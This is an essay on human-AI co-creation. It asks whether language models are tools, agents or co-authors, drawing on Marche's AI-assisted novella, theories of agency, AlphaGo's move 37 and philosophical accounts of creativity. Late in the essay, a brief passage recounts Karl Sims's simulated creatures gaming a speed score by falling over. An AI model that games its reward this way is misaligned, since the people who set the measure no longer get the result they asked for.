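# Human-AI co-creation: are language models tools, agents or co-authors?

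## What tool, agent, author and inventor mean here

Human-AI co-creation means making something through exchanges in which both a person and an AI program shape the result, which may be a novel, a picture, a mathematical proof or an invention. The program is usually a language model, which developers train first to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and then to answer requests and carry out tasks. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

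People disagree about who creates the work when a person works with a language model. Some say the person does, using the model as a tool. Others say the model creates part of the work, sometimes most of it, and still others say the person and model work as a single creative system. The answer matters because the titles of author and inventor bring rights, income, reputation and blame, and because publishers, courts, patent offices and journals have to decide whom to name.

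### One novella and three accounts of who made it

In January 2023 Jacob Weisberg, who ran the publisher Pushkin Industries, asked the Canadian novelist Stephen Marche to produce a novel written by AI. The text had to be 95 percent computer-generated, about 25,000 words long and worth reading. The result, the murder mystery *Death of an Author*, came out that spring.

Marche (2023), in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*, described his process in unusual detail. He made up the plot himself while skating with his daughter and walking with his son. He then gave ChatGPT instructions that specified a passage's content, such as an article in the style of the Toronto Star about a writer named Peggy Firmin, murdered on a bridge on August 14 with no witnesses. He pasted the reply into Sudowrite, a writing program built on the same kind of model, and had it make almost every passage more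 active or more conversational. When he asked directly for Raymond Chandler's style, he got weak pastiche. He got closer by asking for a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry and then having Sudowrite turn it, step by step, into something like Hemingway. He used a third program, Cohere, for memorable lines. He asked it for a simile about the smell of coffee, gave it other descriptions of that smell, and refreshed the screen until he saw one he liked, in which the smell "was like fog burning off a field."

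The tool view is that a language model amplifies what its user can do and that the user is the sole maker of the result. Marche planned the book, knew which styles to ask for and threw out what failed; the coffee line is in the novella because he stopped refreshing when it appeared. Germani and Spitale (2026) defend this view in general terms in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They argue that authorship requires intention, a grasp of purpose, the ability to justify claims and a willingness to answer for them, and that a model has none of these. They grant that a model suggests content on a scale that earlier tools did not, but they hold that the human still performs the decisive act of selecting the material, placing it and taking responsibility for it. A fellow novelist, reviewing the book in *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, thought that Marche had conceded too much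 by sharing the byline, since choosing one output over another is a human decision, much like Duchamp's and Warhol's decisions to put existing objects in a new context.

On the agent view, a language model makes contributions of its own, which the word "tool" leaves out. Marche reports that his request mentioned neither fog nor a field. In an interview with the novelist and podcaster Joanna Penn (2023), he described the project as getting an alien to write a novella, and he was most moved where the programs produced things he would never have thought of. But he also told her that most of the work was just him controlling the machine.

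The joint view holds that person and model form one creative system, so the result belongs to neither alone. The name on the cover, Aidan Marchine, fits this view. It is a blend of "Marche" and "machine" that ChatGPT produced when Marche asked for a pseudonym for the collaboration. The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici has explicitly argued for something like the joint view. He published the book *Hypnocracy* under the invented name Jianwei Xun and later explained that he had woven passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own prose. Germani and Spitale report his view that nobody can clearly say who wrote what, because neither he nor the machines could have done the writing alone. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) draws on literary theory to reach a similar position. It treats authorship as situated and relational, and concludes that if authorship is shared in this way, it no longer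 matters philosophically whether AI supersedes the human author.

Colamedici's reason isn't enough to support the joint view. A photograph would also have been impossible without the camera, but nobody lists the camera as a co-maker. The joint view also requires that the two contributions have fused too thoroughly to be separated. Marche could name the program that the best lines came from, which is some evidence against this.

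The 95 percent figure doesn't help much either. It is a share of the words, so Marche's plot and the murder on the bridge don't add to the human part, and a sentence he put through four rounds of restyling counts entirely as machine writing.

### How a language model produces text

Training begins with human writing, such as books, articles, web pages and computer code. Engineers run the program over a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one.) They repeat this over trillions of words. The result is an enormous formula for which words tend to follow others. It mostly doesn't store texts, although models can reproduce some passages that appeared often in training.

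A model in this state will continue a text but won't reliably answer a question, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers, have people or other programs rate its replies, and adjust its parameters to make highly rated replies more likely. For mathematics and programming, they also reward correct answers, which a computer can check. The developers' preferences about tone and helpfulness influence this training, which is one reason different companies' models write differently.

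When a user sends a request, the model computes a score for each candidate next word, given everything in the exchange so far. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of word i, the sum runs over all candidate words j, and T is the "temperature". A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring words, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

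Suppose a model is completing the line "the smell of coffee was like" and only three words can follow: "smoke" with a score of 2, "fog" with 1 and "velvet" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probability of "smoke" rises to 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at 2. Two runs at a temperature of 1 will produce the same word only about half the time. If a passage contains ten such choices, each with the same probabilities, the chance that two runs match throughout is roughly one in 800. An early difference also changes the scores of all the words after it. This variation is why Marche could refresh the screen and get a new simile.

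Contrary to two popular beliefs, the program doesn't look up other people's sentences and paste them together, and the user's request doesn't determine the words it returns. But the mechanism doesn't settle the dispute between the tool and agent views. Someone who holds the tool view can say that the draw was random and that the only real choice was Marche's decision to stop. A defender of the agent view can answer that "fog" was a candidate because of scores that came from training and had little to do with Marche.

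### Chat windows and AI agents

In a chat window, the model replies to a person's request and then does nothing until the person writes again. Marche had to work this way on his novella. According to the review of it, ChatGPT could then produce only about 600 words per reply, so a person had to prompt for a novel in pieces and put them together.

An AI agent is a language model set up to plan, use software and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The same model can be used with or without this setup, which consists of a program that runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan or a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the run reaches a limit on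 time or money.

The 600-word ceiling no longer applies, even to people who don't use agents. The South African romance writer Coral Hart has published some 370 books in 20 months with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. She says she can now draft a whole book in one sequence (Wilkins, *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, 2026). According to a summary in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), which the newspaper labels as AI-generated, she writes the concept, characters and outline, AI does the drafts and edits, and a human proofreader looks for errors and telltale signs of AI. Hart makes most of her decisions before drafting starts, whereas Marche made his every few hundred words. Her method therefore involves much less of the selection that Germani and Spitale consider the decisive human act.

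A program can gain independence without reducing the person's, though. *CoWriter* (2026) presents a system in which an AI agent leads a writer through stages based on how human co-authors work. A monitoring component keeps the lead agent to the method, and a separate reviewer agent comments on the draft without having seen how it was written. The design is meant to keep the human in control of the perspective, the narrative and the checking of claims. The system drew about twice as many successful agent engagements as a plain language model.

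In "AI agent", "agent" is an engineering term. In philosophy, an agent is a being that acts for its own goals or reasons, and calling a product an agent doesn't settle whether it is one. Researchers who study how people use computers use the word in a third sense. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers and found set-ups ranging from passive tools to cooperative partners. They ascribe "apparent" agency to machines, meaning the capacity to think and act that a machine seems to have while someone is using it, and deliberately leave the question of true intention to philosophers. So when a study in this field finds that writers felt they had a partner, the finding describes the writers' experience and doesn't show that the program has intentions of its own.

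### Four questions that people run together

Marche has called the technology "just another tool" and an alien. He has written that he is the book's legal author and also that the sentence "Stephen Marche wrote *Death of an Author*" would be factually inaccurate. Much of the apparent contradiction goes away if he was answering different questions: whether the model is an agent, whether it is creative, whether it is an author or inventor, and whether it deserves credit. People infer a yes to one of these questions from a yes to the one before it, but that inference fails even for humans.

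Being an agent doesn't make someone's work creative. Hart's proofreader is an agent by anyone's standard, with reasons for taking the job and for moving a comma, but correcting errors in a finished romance is not creative work.

Being creative doesn't make someone an author either. In Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026), the crime novelist Ajay Chowdhury says he discusses ideas with ChatGPT as he might with his editor at Penguin, and discards 95 percent of what comes up. He once used it to work out how a captive might escape a killer's trap with only fertiliser and gardening tools. If his editor had come up with a brilliant answer, the editor would have been creative, but Chowdhury would still be the author of the novel.

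A professor who puts together a letter of recommendation from stock phrases is its author and has to answer for it, but has earned no credit for the writing.

Denying that a language model is an agent may imply more than affirming it. If only agents can create, then a model that isn't an agent isn't creative either, whatever its products are like, and that claim is much harder to assess.

In the broadest sense, an author is whoever counts as the maker of a work, but philosophers, copyright lawyers and scholarly journals apply different tests, and the same person can pass one and fail another. "Inventor" is a narrower term, which in patent law means the natural person who conceived the claimed invention. In the United States, conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

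### Which evidence answers which question

Whether a model is an agent is mostly a matter for argument. Experiments can show how a model behaves, but not which behaviour would count as having reasons. Experiments can answer more of the questions about creativity. They can measure how novel or good the products are and what changes when a person works with a model instead of alone, though only argument can settle whether creating requires an agent.

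Case records (drafts, prompts and logs) are evidence of who contributed what, and so they bear on authorship, but they often prove less than they seem to. In November 2026 a literary agent dropped a novelist after a publisher had run her manuscript through AI-detection software. The novelist produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but these didn't remove the suspicion. As Friedman (2026) explains in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, writers can use AI throughout revision, so drafts don't show who wrote them. A complete log of prompts and replies would be better evidence, but it would still omit whatever the person thought and never typed. Marche's account is self-reported and comes from someone selling a book.

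Surveys record what people do and believe. A Cambridge study cited by Gulf Today found that a third of the UK novelists surveyed were using generative AI in their writing process. The true share is probably higher, since many would rather not admit it. We can't tell from this figure who made any particular book. Surveys are better suited to questions about credit, where people's beliefs are the subject. Those beliefs can be odd. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites work by Draxler and colleagues in which people often did not think they had authored AI-generated text but declared themselves its authors anyway.

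Court and patent-office decisions determine who legally counts as an author or inventor in one country, and they can change. They are poor evidence of who had the idea. A statute that allows only natural persons to be inventors would exclude a program even if the program had done all the inventing. Professional rules on credit have a similar limit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, whom Germani and Spitale cite, proposed in 2024 that researchers who use a language model should vet its output, make a substantial contribution of their own and disclose the model's part. A journal editor could enforce all of these requirements without deciding whether the model is creative.

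## The argument that language models are tools

The tool view combines two claims: that a language model is not a maker of the result, and that its user is the only maker. Its defenders can draw on four premises:

1. The model acts only when someone asks it to.
2. Its competence comes from human writing.
3. It has no stake in the result and no purpose of its own.
4. A person selects the result.

Anyone who accepts all of these claims has good reason to treat ChatGPT as a very large thesaurus. A thesaurus does nothing until someone opens it, other people wrote it, it has no interest in the poem, and the poet picks the word.

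### From Lovelace to "normal technology"

The idea that computing machines are tools is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its job was to make available what they already knew. But she also suggested inventing arbitrary laws for mathematical series and setting the engine to work on them. This would produce numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that they would be much use.

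The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the idea into a research programme. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect who has already thought up several layouts for a building on a steep hillside. The architect enters walls and floors, and the computer redraws the view on a screen. When the architect checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes all the decisions, but Engelbart called the computer the architect's "clerk", a word for an employee.

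The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the view for current AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. Human biology has hardly changed, they argue, but knowledge and technology have made modern people far more powerful than their distant ancestors. In their view, capable AI adds to the power of the people who use it, as earlier tools did, and more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

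Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription can't help decide who made a novel, because people can keep control of AI under almost any division of the work. The same is true of a proposal by the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, want developers to build AI systems as intelligent tools, not as proxies for human agency.

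In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses what countless producers and buyers know into one number. Similarly, a model compresses an enormous body of text, losing some information, into a form that people can rework on request, such as by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. Farrell and colleagues think that users take a chatbot for a person because people have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day be an intelligent agent, but they deny that enlarging language models will produce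 one.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) has described language models as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. He and Henry Farrell maintain this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a "category error" to think that such models are becoming agents with motives of their own.

### Acting only when asked

Translators, lawyers and ghostwriters also work mostly on request, and a client doesn't become the translator by asking for a translation.

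The premise is also less true than it was. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes how an AI agent built him a program for searching his writing. In under an hour, it copied his website, downloaded the software it needed, set up the search system and added an interface. He now wants "lieutenant" agents that will assign work to other agents while he sleeps. Clark's company sells such systems, but this kind of work is no longer unusual, and agents can now work for hours without direction. The person still makes the request, but may take no part in most of the steps that follow.

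Turing (1950) illustrated this difference in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. On Lovelace's account, he wrote, a machine is like a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He then compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, an idea may produce a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine super-critical.

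A piano string is a poor comparison for an AI agent, since one request can set off hundreds of steps. But continuing long after the trigger doesn't by itself make something an agent, because a forest fire also burns long after the match has gone out.

The translator and the model both work on request, but the translator takes the job for reasons such as money or love of the book, and can turn it down for reasons of her own. Models refuse some requests too, because their developers trained them to. So if acting on request counts against the model, it does so only because the model has no purposes that the request could serve.

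### Learning from human writing

Turing treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think, and he gave several answers. He argued that the machines of her day gave her no reason to believe a machine could learn, but that this tells us little about later machines. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in working them out.

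Turing is right about teaching, since a pianist who learned everything from teachers and recordings is still the one playing the concert. His point about surprise is weaker. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. Its replies were surprising, but no one would call them a contribution to anything. He also remarked that noticing a surprise takes the same creative act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine, and a book can surprise us without being an agent.

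Farrell and colleagues think that people, unlike models, learn by perceiving and acting on a changing world, revising their picture of it as evidence comes in, and setting themselves new goals. If nobody learned this way, a cultural technology would have nothing new to pass on. This contrast is fair for a model that has only learned to continue texts. It fits less well when developers reward a model for correct answers in mathematics or for working code, because the model's own attempts, and whether they succeed, also shape what it can do.

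How a system acquired a skill doesn't seem to settle whether it is an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than a description of the game. It didn't learn from human games, but that doesn't make it any more of an agent than a program trained on grandmasters' games.

The premise about human writing is also a problem for the tool view's other claim, that the user is the sole maker. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's replies. Farrell and Shalizi add that, with the right access to a model and its training text, researchers can trace connections from an output back to individual sources.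 If all these people helped to make the letter, the applicant didn't make it alone. A defender of the tool view can answer that every writer draws on the people they have read, and nobody credits those people as co-authors. But this answer treats the model's training like a writer's education, and the premise was supposed to show how different they are.

### Three conditions for being an agent

The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that a model has no purposes of its own. The philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make the fullest case for this claim in *Transforming Agency*. They belong to a tradition that explains minds by the activity of living bodies rather than by information processing. In 2009, Barandiaran and others distilled accounts from several fields into a definition of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. *Transforming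 Agency* turns this definition into three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, and its standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

**Individuality.** An agent produces and maintains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, makes the parts of the cell and the membrane around them. People also have an identity made up of habits, which they maintain and change by acting. A language model does not meet this condition, because engineers build and maintain it, and its parameters stay the same however many conversations it has. It is also hard to say whether the agent would be the input text, the mathematical operations on that text, or the hardware, which could be replaced without changing those operations.

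**Normativity.** An agent's own make-up determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the cell alive, and poison is bad because it breaks the cell down. Nothing is good or bad for a model in this sense. Engineers choose how to measure error in training, and a model keeps running when its answers are wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros add that ChatGPT can often find its mistakes when a user asks about them, but doesn't notice them unprompted.

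**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of what it does. A nurse looking after a patient serves the patient's goals, but the nurse is the one acting. A chatbot responds to prompts, so the user is the source of the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros qualify this point, because engineers can give a model memory, planning routines and software tools. Its earlier outputs then steer its later ones, and it is no longer purely reactive. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

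Part of this argument is out of date. An AI agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and rewrite the code without anyone pointing out the mistake. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is also affected by its own past activity, unlike a plain model. But neither change gives the system a stake in anything. Someone else decided that a crash counts as failure, and losing the notes doesn't harm the system in the way starvation harms a bacterium. Training by reward doesn't give it a stake either. Turing defined punishment as a signal that makes the preceding behaviour less likely to recur and reward as one that makes it more likely, and he pointed out that neither definition presupposes feelings in the machine.

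Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions, which an agent does for ends of its own, from operations, which a machine carries out and people interpret as serving an end. They use "task" for anything that can be done either way, so a translator and a program can perform the same task, but only the translator acts. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Its training text is full of human purposes, so its output has the structure of purposeful writing, and further training keeps that output within limits that people accept. The user supplies much of the sense that somebody is there, as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

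Their position, though, is much closer to the joint view than to the tool view. They reject the dismissive label "stochastic parrot", and they think that when a program keeps completing a writer's sentences, the intention behind the text forms between the writer and the program. They also think no earlier instrument has affected its user so intimately.

Their conclusion about agency does little to settle who made a text. The bacterium meets all three conditions but could never come up with a simile, while the program that produced Marche's line about fog burning off a field meets none of them in full. So agency in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for contributing to a piece of writing, whether or not it is necessary for creativity. Someone could accept everything Barandiaran and Almendros say about agency and still hold the agent view, which is only about what the model contributes.

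### Less demanding accounts of agency

Many philosophers require less of an agent. Functionalists define mental states by how they connect incoming information, other states and behaviour. A person who reads that it will rain, knows what umbrellas are for and takes one has made the kind of inference that matters to functionalists, and models make such inferences too. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that on this view a language model comfortably counts as an agent. Luciano Floridi, whom they discuss at length, describes models as agency without intelligence. For him, an agent must be able to perform certain actions and to do so without outside control.

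Daniel Dennett's account is the best known of this kind. We take the "intentional stance" when we predict a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them. For example, the practical way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to win. For Dennett, if predicting this way works reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the beliefs and goals are real.

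AI agents fit these accounts better than chatbots do. An agent's goal, its plan and its notes on what has happened so far are all written out as text, and they function somewhat like a person's goals and beliefs. If a download had failed while Clark's agent was working, an observer could reasonably have predicted that the agent would look for another copy of the software, because it was trying to build a search tool and the software was missing.

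Barandiaran and Almendros object that such definitions are too broad. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into it by the wind is not, although both involve the same body. Likewise, an output isn't an action just because a system produced it. The Oxford Internet Institute also defines agency more strictly, as acting with forethought, intention and the capacity to regulate and reflect on oneself. In its view, machines can't currently do this.

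Better models won't end this disagreement, because Floridi already counts them as agents, and a model could write perfect novels and still fail the test that a bacterium passes. If the bar for agency is low, being an agent is also nowhere near enough to justify naming a model as an author, since a chess program is an agent too.

### Choosing what to keep

Germani and Spitale regard selection as the decisive human act. Of the argument's premises, only this one gives the user a positive part in the work. But a magazine editor who picks one poem out of 300 submissions hasn't written it.

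Turing's argument about teaching helps to show how much a choice can contribute. He noted that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information passed on cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The same limit applies to a writer who only accepts or rejects drafts.

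Suppose a line has ten words, with four equally likely candidates for each. There are 4^10, or about a million, possible lines, and it takes log2(4^10) = 20 yes-or-no choices to single one out. A writer who reads 16 drafts and keeps one has made the equivalent of log2(16) = 4 such choices. The program's random draws account for the other 16. This count doesn't measure how valuable each choice is. The writer's four may be what makes the line good, and her instructions influenced which words were likely, but her choice of draft didn't determine most of the wording.

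A defender of the tool view can point to photographers, who don't specify every leaf in a picture and are still its sole makers. The comparison is serious, but the leaves in a photograph come from a scene the photographer saw and pointed the camera at. Marche had only made a request about coffee, and the fog did not come from a scene in front of him.

The human's role in selecting output also shrinks as systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in chess, a person teamed with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops to having a human approve every decision of an AI system, because the reviewer tends to approve decisions without scrutiny. These are sensible ways to control a system, but they don't make a person the author of its output, just as inspecting a house doesn't make someone its designer.

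People still need to check the work of AI agents, because small errors add up. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an automated cook that is 98 percent accurate but leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 36 percent. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but not to credit that person with the work, just as a law firm partner who catches mistakes in a junior's brief doesn't get credit for writing it.

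### Being a tool and an agent at once

A thing can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes how someone uses it and "agent" describes what it is. A passenger, for instance, uses a taxi driver as a means of getting to the station. Kant's rule only forbids treating people merely as means, since people use one another as means all the time and mostly do no wrong by it. Yet the dispute over AI often treats "tool" and "agent" as mutually exclusive. The Oxford Internet Institute, for instance, lists "tool" and "collaborator" as alternative descriptions of AI.

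Clark looks forward to a working day among "digital djinn" that increasingly act of their own free will, but on his behalf and for his ends, and he sees no conflict between the two. The mention of free will is rhetorical, but the rest is coherent because he can decide what the work is for and still leave the agents to decide much of how to do it.

Even if a language model isn't an agent, it can contribute something to the result that didn't come from the user. A typist determines every letter that a typewriter prints. Engelbart's architect didn't know about the glare, but he knew exactly what to ask and could have worked out the answer with a pencil. Marche could recognise a good line about coffee, but he couldn't have described this one beforehand without writing it himself. On the tool view, he gets full credit for recognising the line, but the view doesn't explain where the line came from.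 The model's lack of purpose may mean that a person has to answer for the book, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the model. The markets that Farrell and colleagues compare to language models have no purposes either, yet a baker can learn from the price of flour that a harvest has failed somewhere she has never heard of.

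## Whether creating something requires an agent

Many philosophers accept the agency requirement, the view that only an agent can be creative, however new and valuable a thing's products are. A baker can learn something new from the price of flour, but nobody would call the price creative. These philosophers would say the same about a simile from a language model.

### New, surprising and valuable

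Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough because, as Kant pointed out, there can be original nonsense. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added a third condition, surprise, and defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that meet all three.

An idea may be new to its maker or new in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton, whose calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first, because it was new to Newton. Boden treats newness to the maker as the more basic kind, since anything new in history must also be new to whoever made it.

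She also distinguishes three ways of producing a surprise. The simplest is to combine familiar ideas, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. Another is to explore what she calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own elements and rules. Dickens did this when he described Scrooge by putting seven adjectives in front of "sinner", which English grammar had always allowed. The most radical way is to change the rules, which makes possible results that the old rules ruled out. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped one of Euclid's axioms.

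### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Strong players often press down on an opponent like this, but rarely from so high up, because doing so lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply and lost the game. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played there at about one in 10,000.

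AlphaGo isn't a language model, but it makes a cleaner example than a novel does, because a game has a winner. One of its neural networks learned from 28.4 million moves in human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. Another estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo also played many millions of games against itself. During a match, it searched ahead by trying out moves, and at each step it tried the one with the highest value of

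Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the probability from the first network, N is the number of trials made from this position, n is the number of those trials that began with this move, and c is a constant. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 10,000 trials. If 8,000 of them tested a conventional move with a P of one half, that move's bonus is 0.5 × 100 / 8,001, or about 0.006. An untested move with a P of one in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01. Unless the conventional move has a higher Q, the search tries the unlikely one next. If that trial goes well, the unlikely move's Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marta Halina credits this kind of exploration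 with taking AlphaGo beyond its training.

Move 37 was clearly surprising and valuable. AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move (P) was tiny, but its estimate of the move's value (Q) was high enough for AlphaGo to choose it. The move's novelty is harder to establish. By move 37, almost every game of Go has reached a position that has never occurred before, so even an ordinary move would have been new. The interesting novelty was in the type of move, but AlphaGo may have played that type against itself long before its match with Lee.

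AlphaGo's move fits all three of Boden's kinds of creativity, depending on how we describe it. It was combinational because pressing on a stone from above and playing on the fifth line were both familiar, but doing both at that stage of a game was not. It was exploratory if the space of possibilities is set by the rules of Go, which permit the move. It was transformational if the space is the style in which professionals then played, because the move broke one of that style's rules. Professionals have since taken up many ideas from programs like AlphaGo.

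But move 37 broke only rules held by the people watching, not any of AlphaGo's own. According to the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), in the deepest cases of creativity people think something that the conceptual spaces in their own minds had made unthinkable. AlphaGo's network gave move 37 a low probability but never excluded it.

### The case for requiring an agent

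Boden's definition leaves open what sort of thing can be creative. The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks this makes it far too broad. An oyster produces a beautiful new pearl, and the movement of the earth's crust produces unique diamonds, but neither is creative. Nor is someone who knocks over some paints while walking through a studio, even if the paints happen to land on a canvas and form a beautiful picture.

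Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, build a general argument on cases like these. With the steps set out separately, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some things are new and valuable but not creative, such as an intricate snowflake or a lucky spill of paint.
2. So whether a thing is creative also depends on how it came about.
3. Snowflakes and spills lack an agent who brought them about other than by accident.
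4. "Creative" is a word of praise, and we praise only those who are responsible for what they do.
5. So a thing is creative only if it is the non-accidental result of agency.

The spill shows why step 5 needs the word "non-accidental". Somebody knocked over the paints, but an agent's involvement isn't enough. Gaut also requires what he calls "flair", which means the maker must have a purpose, understand the field, judge when its rules apply, and evaluate the work along the way to know when to change course or stop.

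Paul and Stokes add three supporting arguments. First, someone who calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative and is asked why will probably talk about how Pollock worked, dripping and throwing paint onto a canvas on the floor. Second, "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and so does "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it." Third, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce things like our artworks and tools by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think nothing in that world would be creative. They admit that none of these arguments is conclusive alone, but think that together they make a strong case.

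If creating something requires an agent, calling a product creative always assumes something about how it was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who admires an arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative. If she learns that the wind and waves put the stones there, she can still find them pretty, but she has to take back the word "creative".

### What a snowflake and a spill have in common

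Steps 1 and 2 are convincing, but there is a better argument for step 2 than snowflakes. Suppose two mathematicians hand in the same page of calculus, but one worked it out and the other copied it. Only the first has been creative, which is a problem for anyone who judges creativity by products alone. Judges need to know enough about where a product came from to rule out copying, although the psychologist Teresa Amabile has written that they shouldn't need to know its origin.

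Step 3 is much less secure. No agent meant to make snowflakes, pearls or spilled paint, but the processes that produce them also don't respond to how good the result is. A snowflake forms in the same way whether it turns out beautiful or ugly. So we can't tell from these cases whether creating something requires an agent or only some way of telling good results from bad ones and keeping the good.

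To separate the two explanations, we need a process that selects for good results without an agent. Evolution is one, and here people's intuitions differ. Gaut's supporters refuse to call it creative, but the philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner call it creative while granting that it has no intentions, and Boden has been willing to say the same. AlphaGo is another such process, at least if it isn't an agent. It played move 37 because the move had done well in its search, and it would have played elsewhere if the move had done badly. So we can't use the snowflake to decide whether AlphaGo is creative.

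A defender of the agency requirement could reply that AlphaGo responded only to a score, and that people had decided what the score should measure. A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behavior, as it did in 1994 when Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures that were supposed to learn to walk. He scored them by their average speed over the ground, and some of the most successful grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. This was new and surprising, but it was valuable only by Sims's measure. Still, the reply is not enough, because an architect who enters a competition also works to criteria that somebody else wrote.

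Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, define creativity without requiring agency. They start from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison of a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the harmony is no accident, though the guitar didn't intend it. Pearson and colleagues object that a single harmonious result could still be a fluke, and that a machine might produce the same thing over and over. They therefore define creativity as an ability, which requires the maker to be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things again, and not at random. Someone who makes a good picture by accidentally knocking over paints fails this test, as does a monkey that once types a good poem. Emily Brontë passes with a single novel, because *Wuthering Heights* took planning and many smaller feats of invention, so she could almost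 certainly have written another good book.

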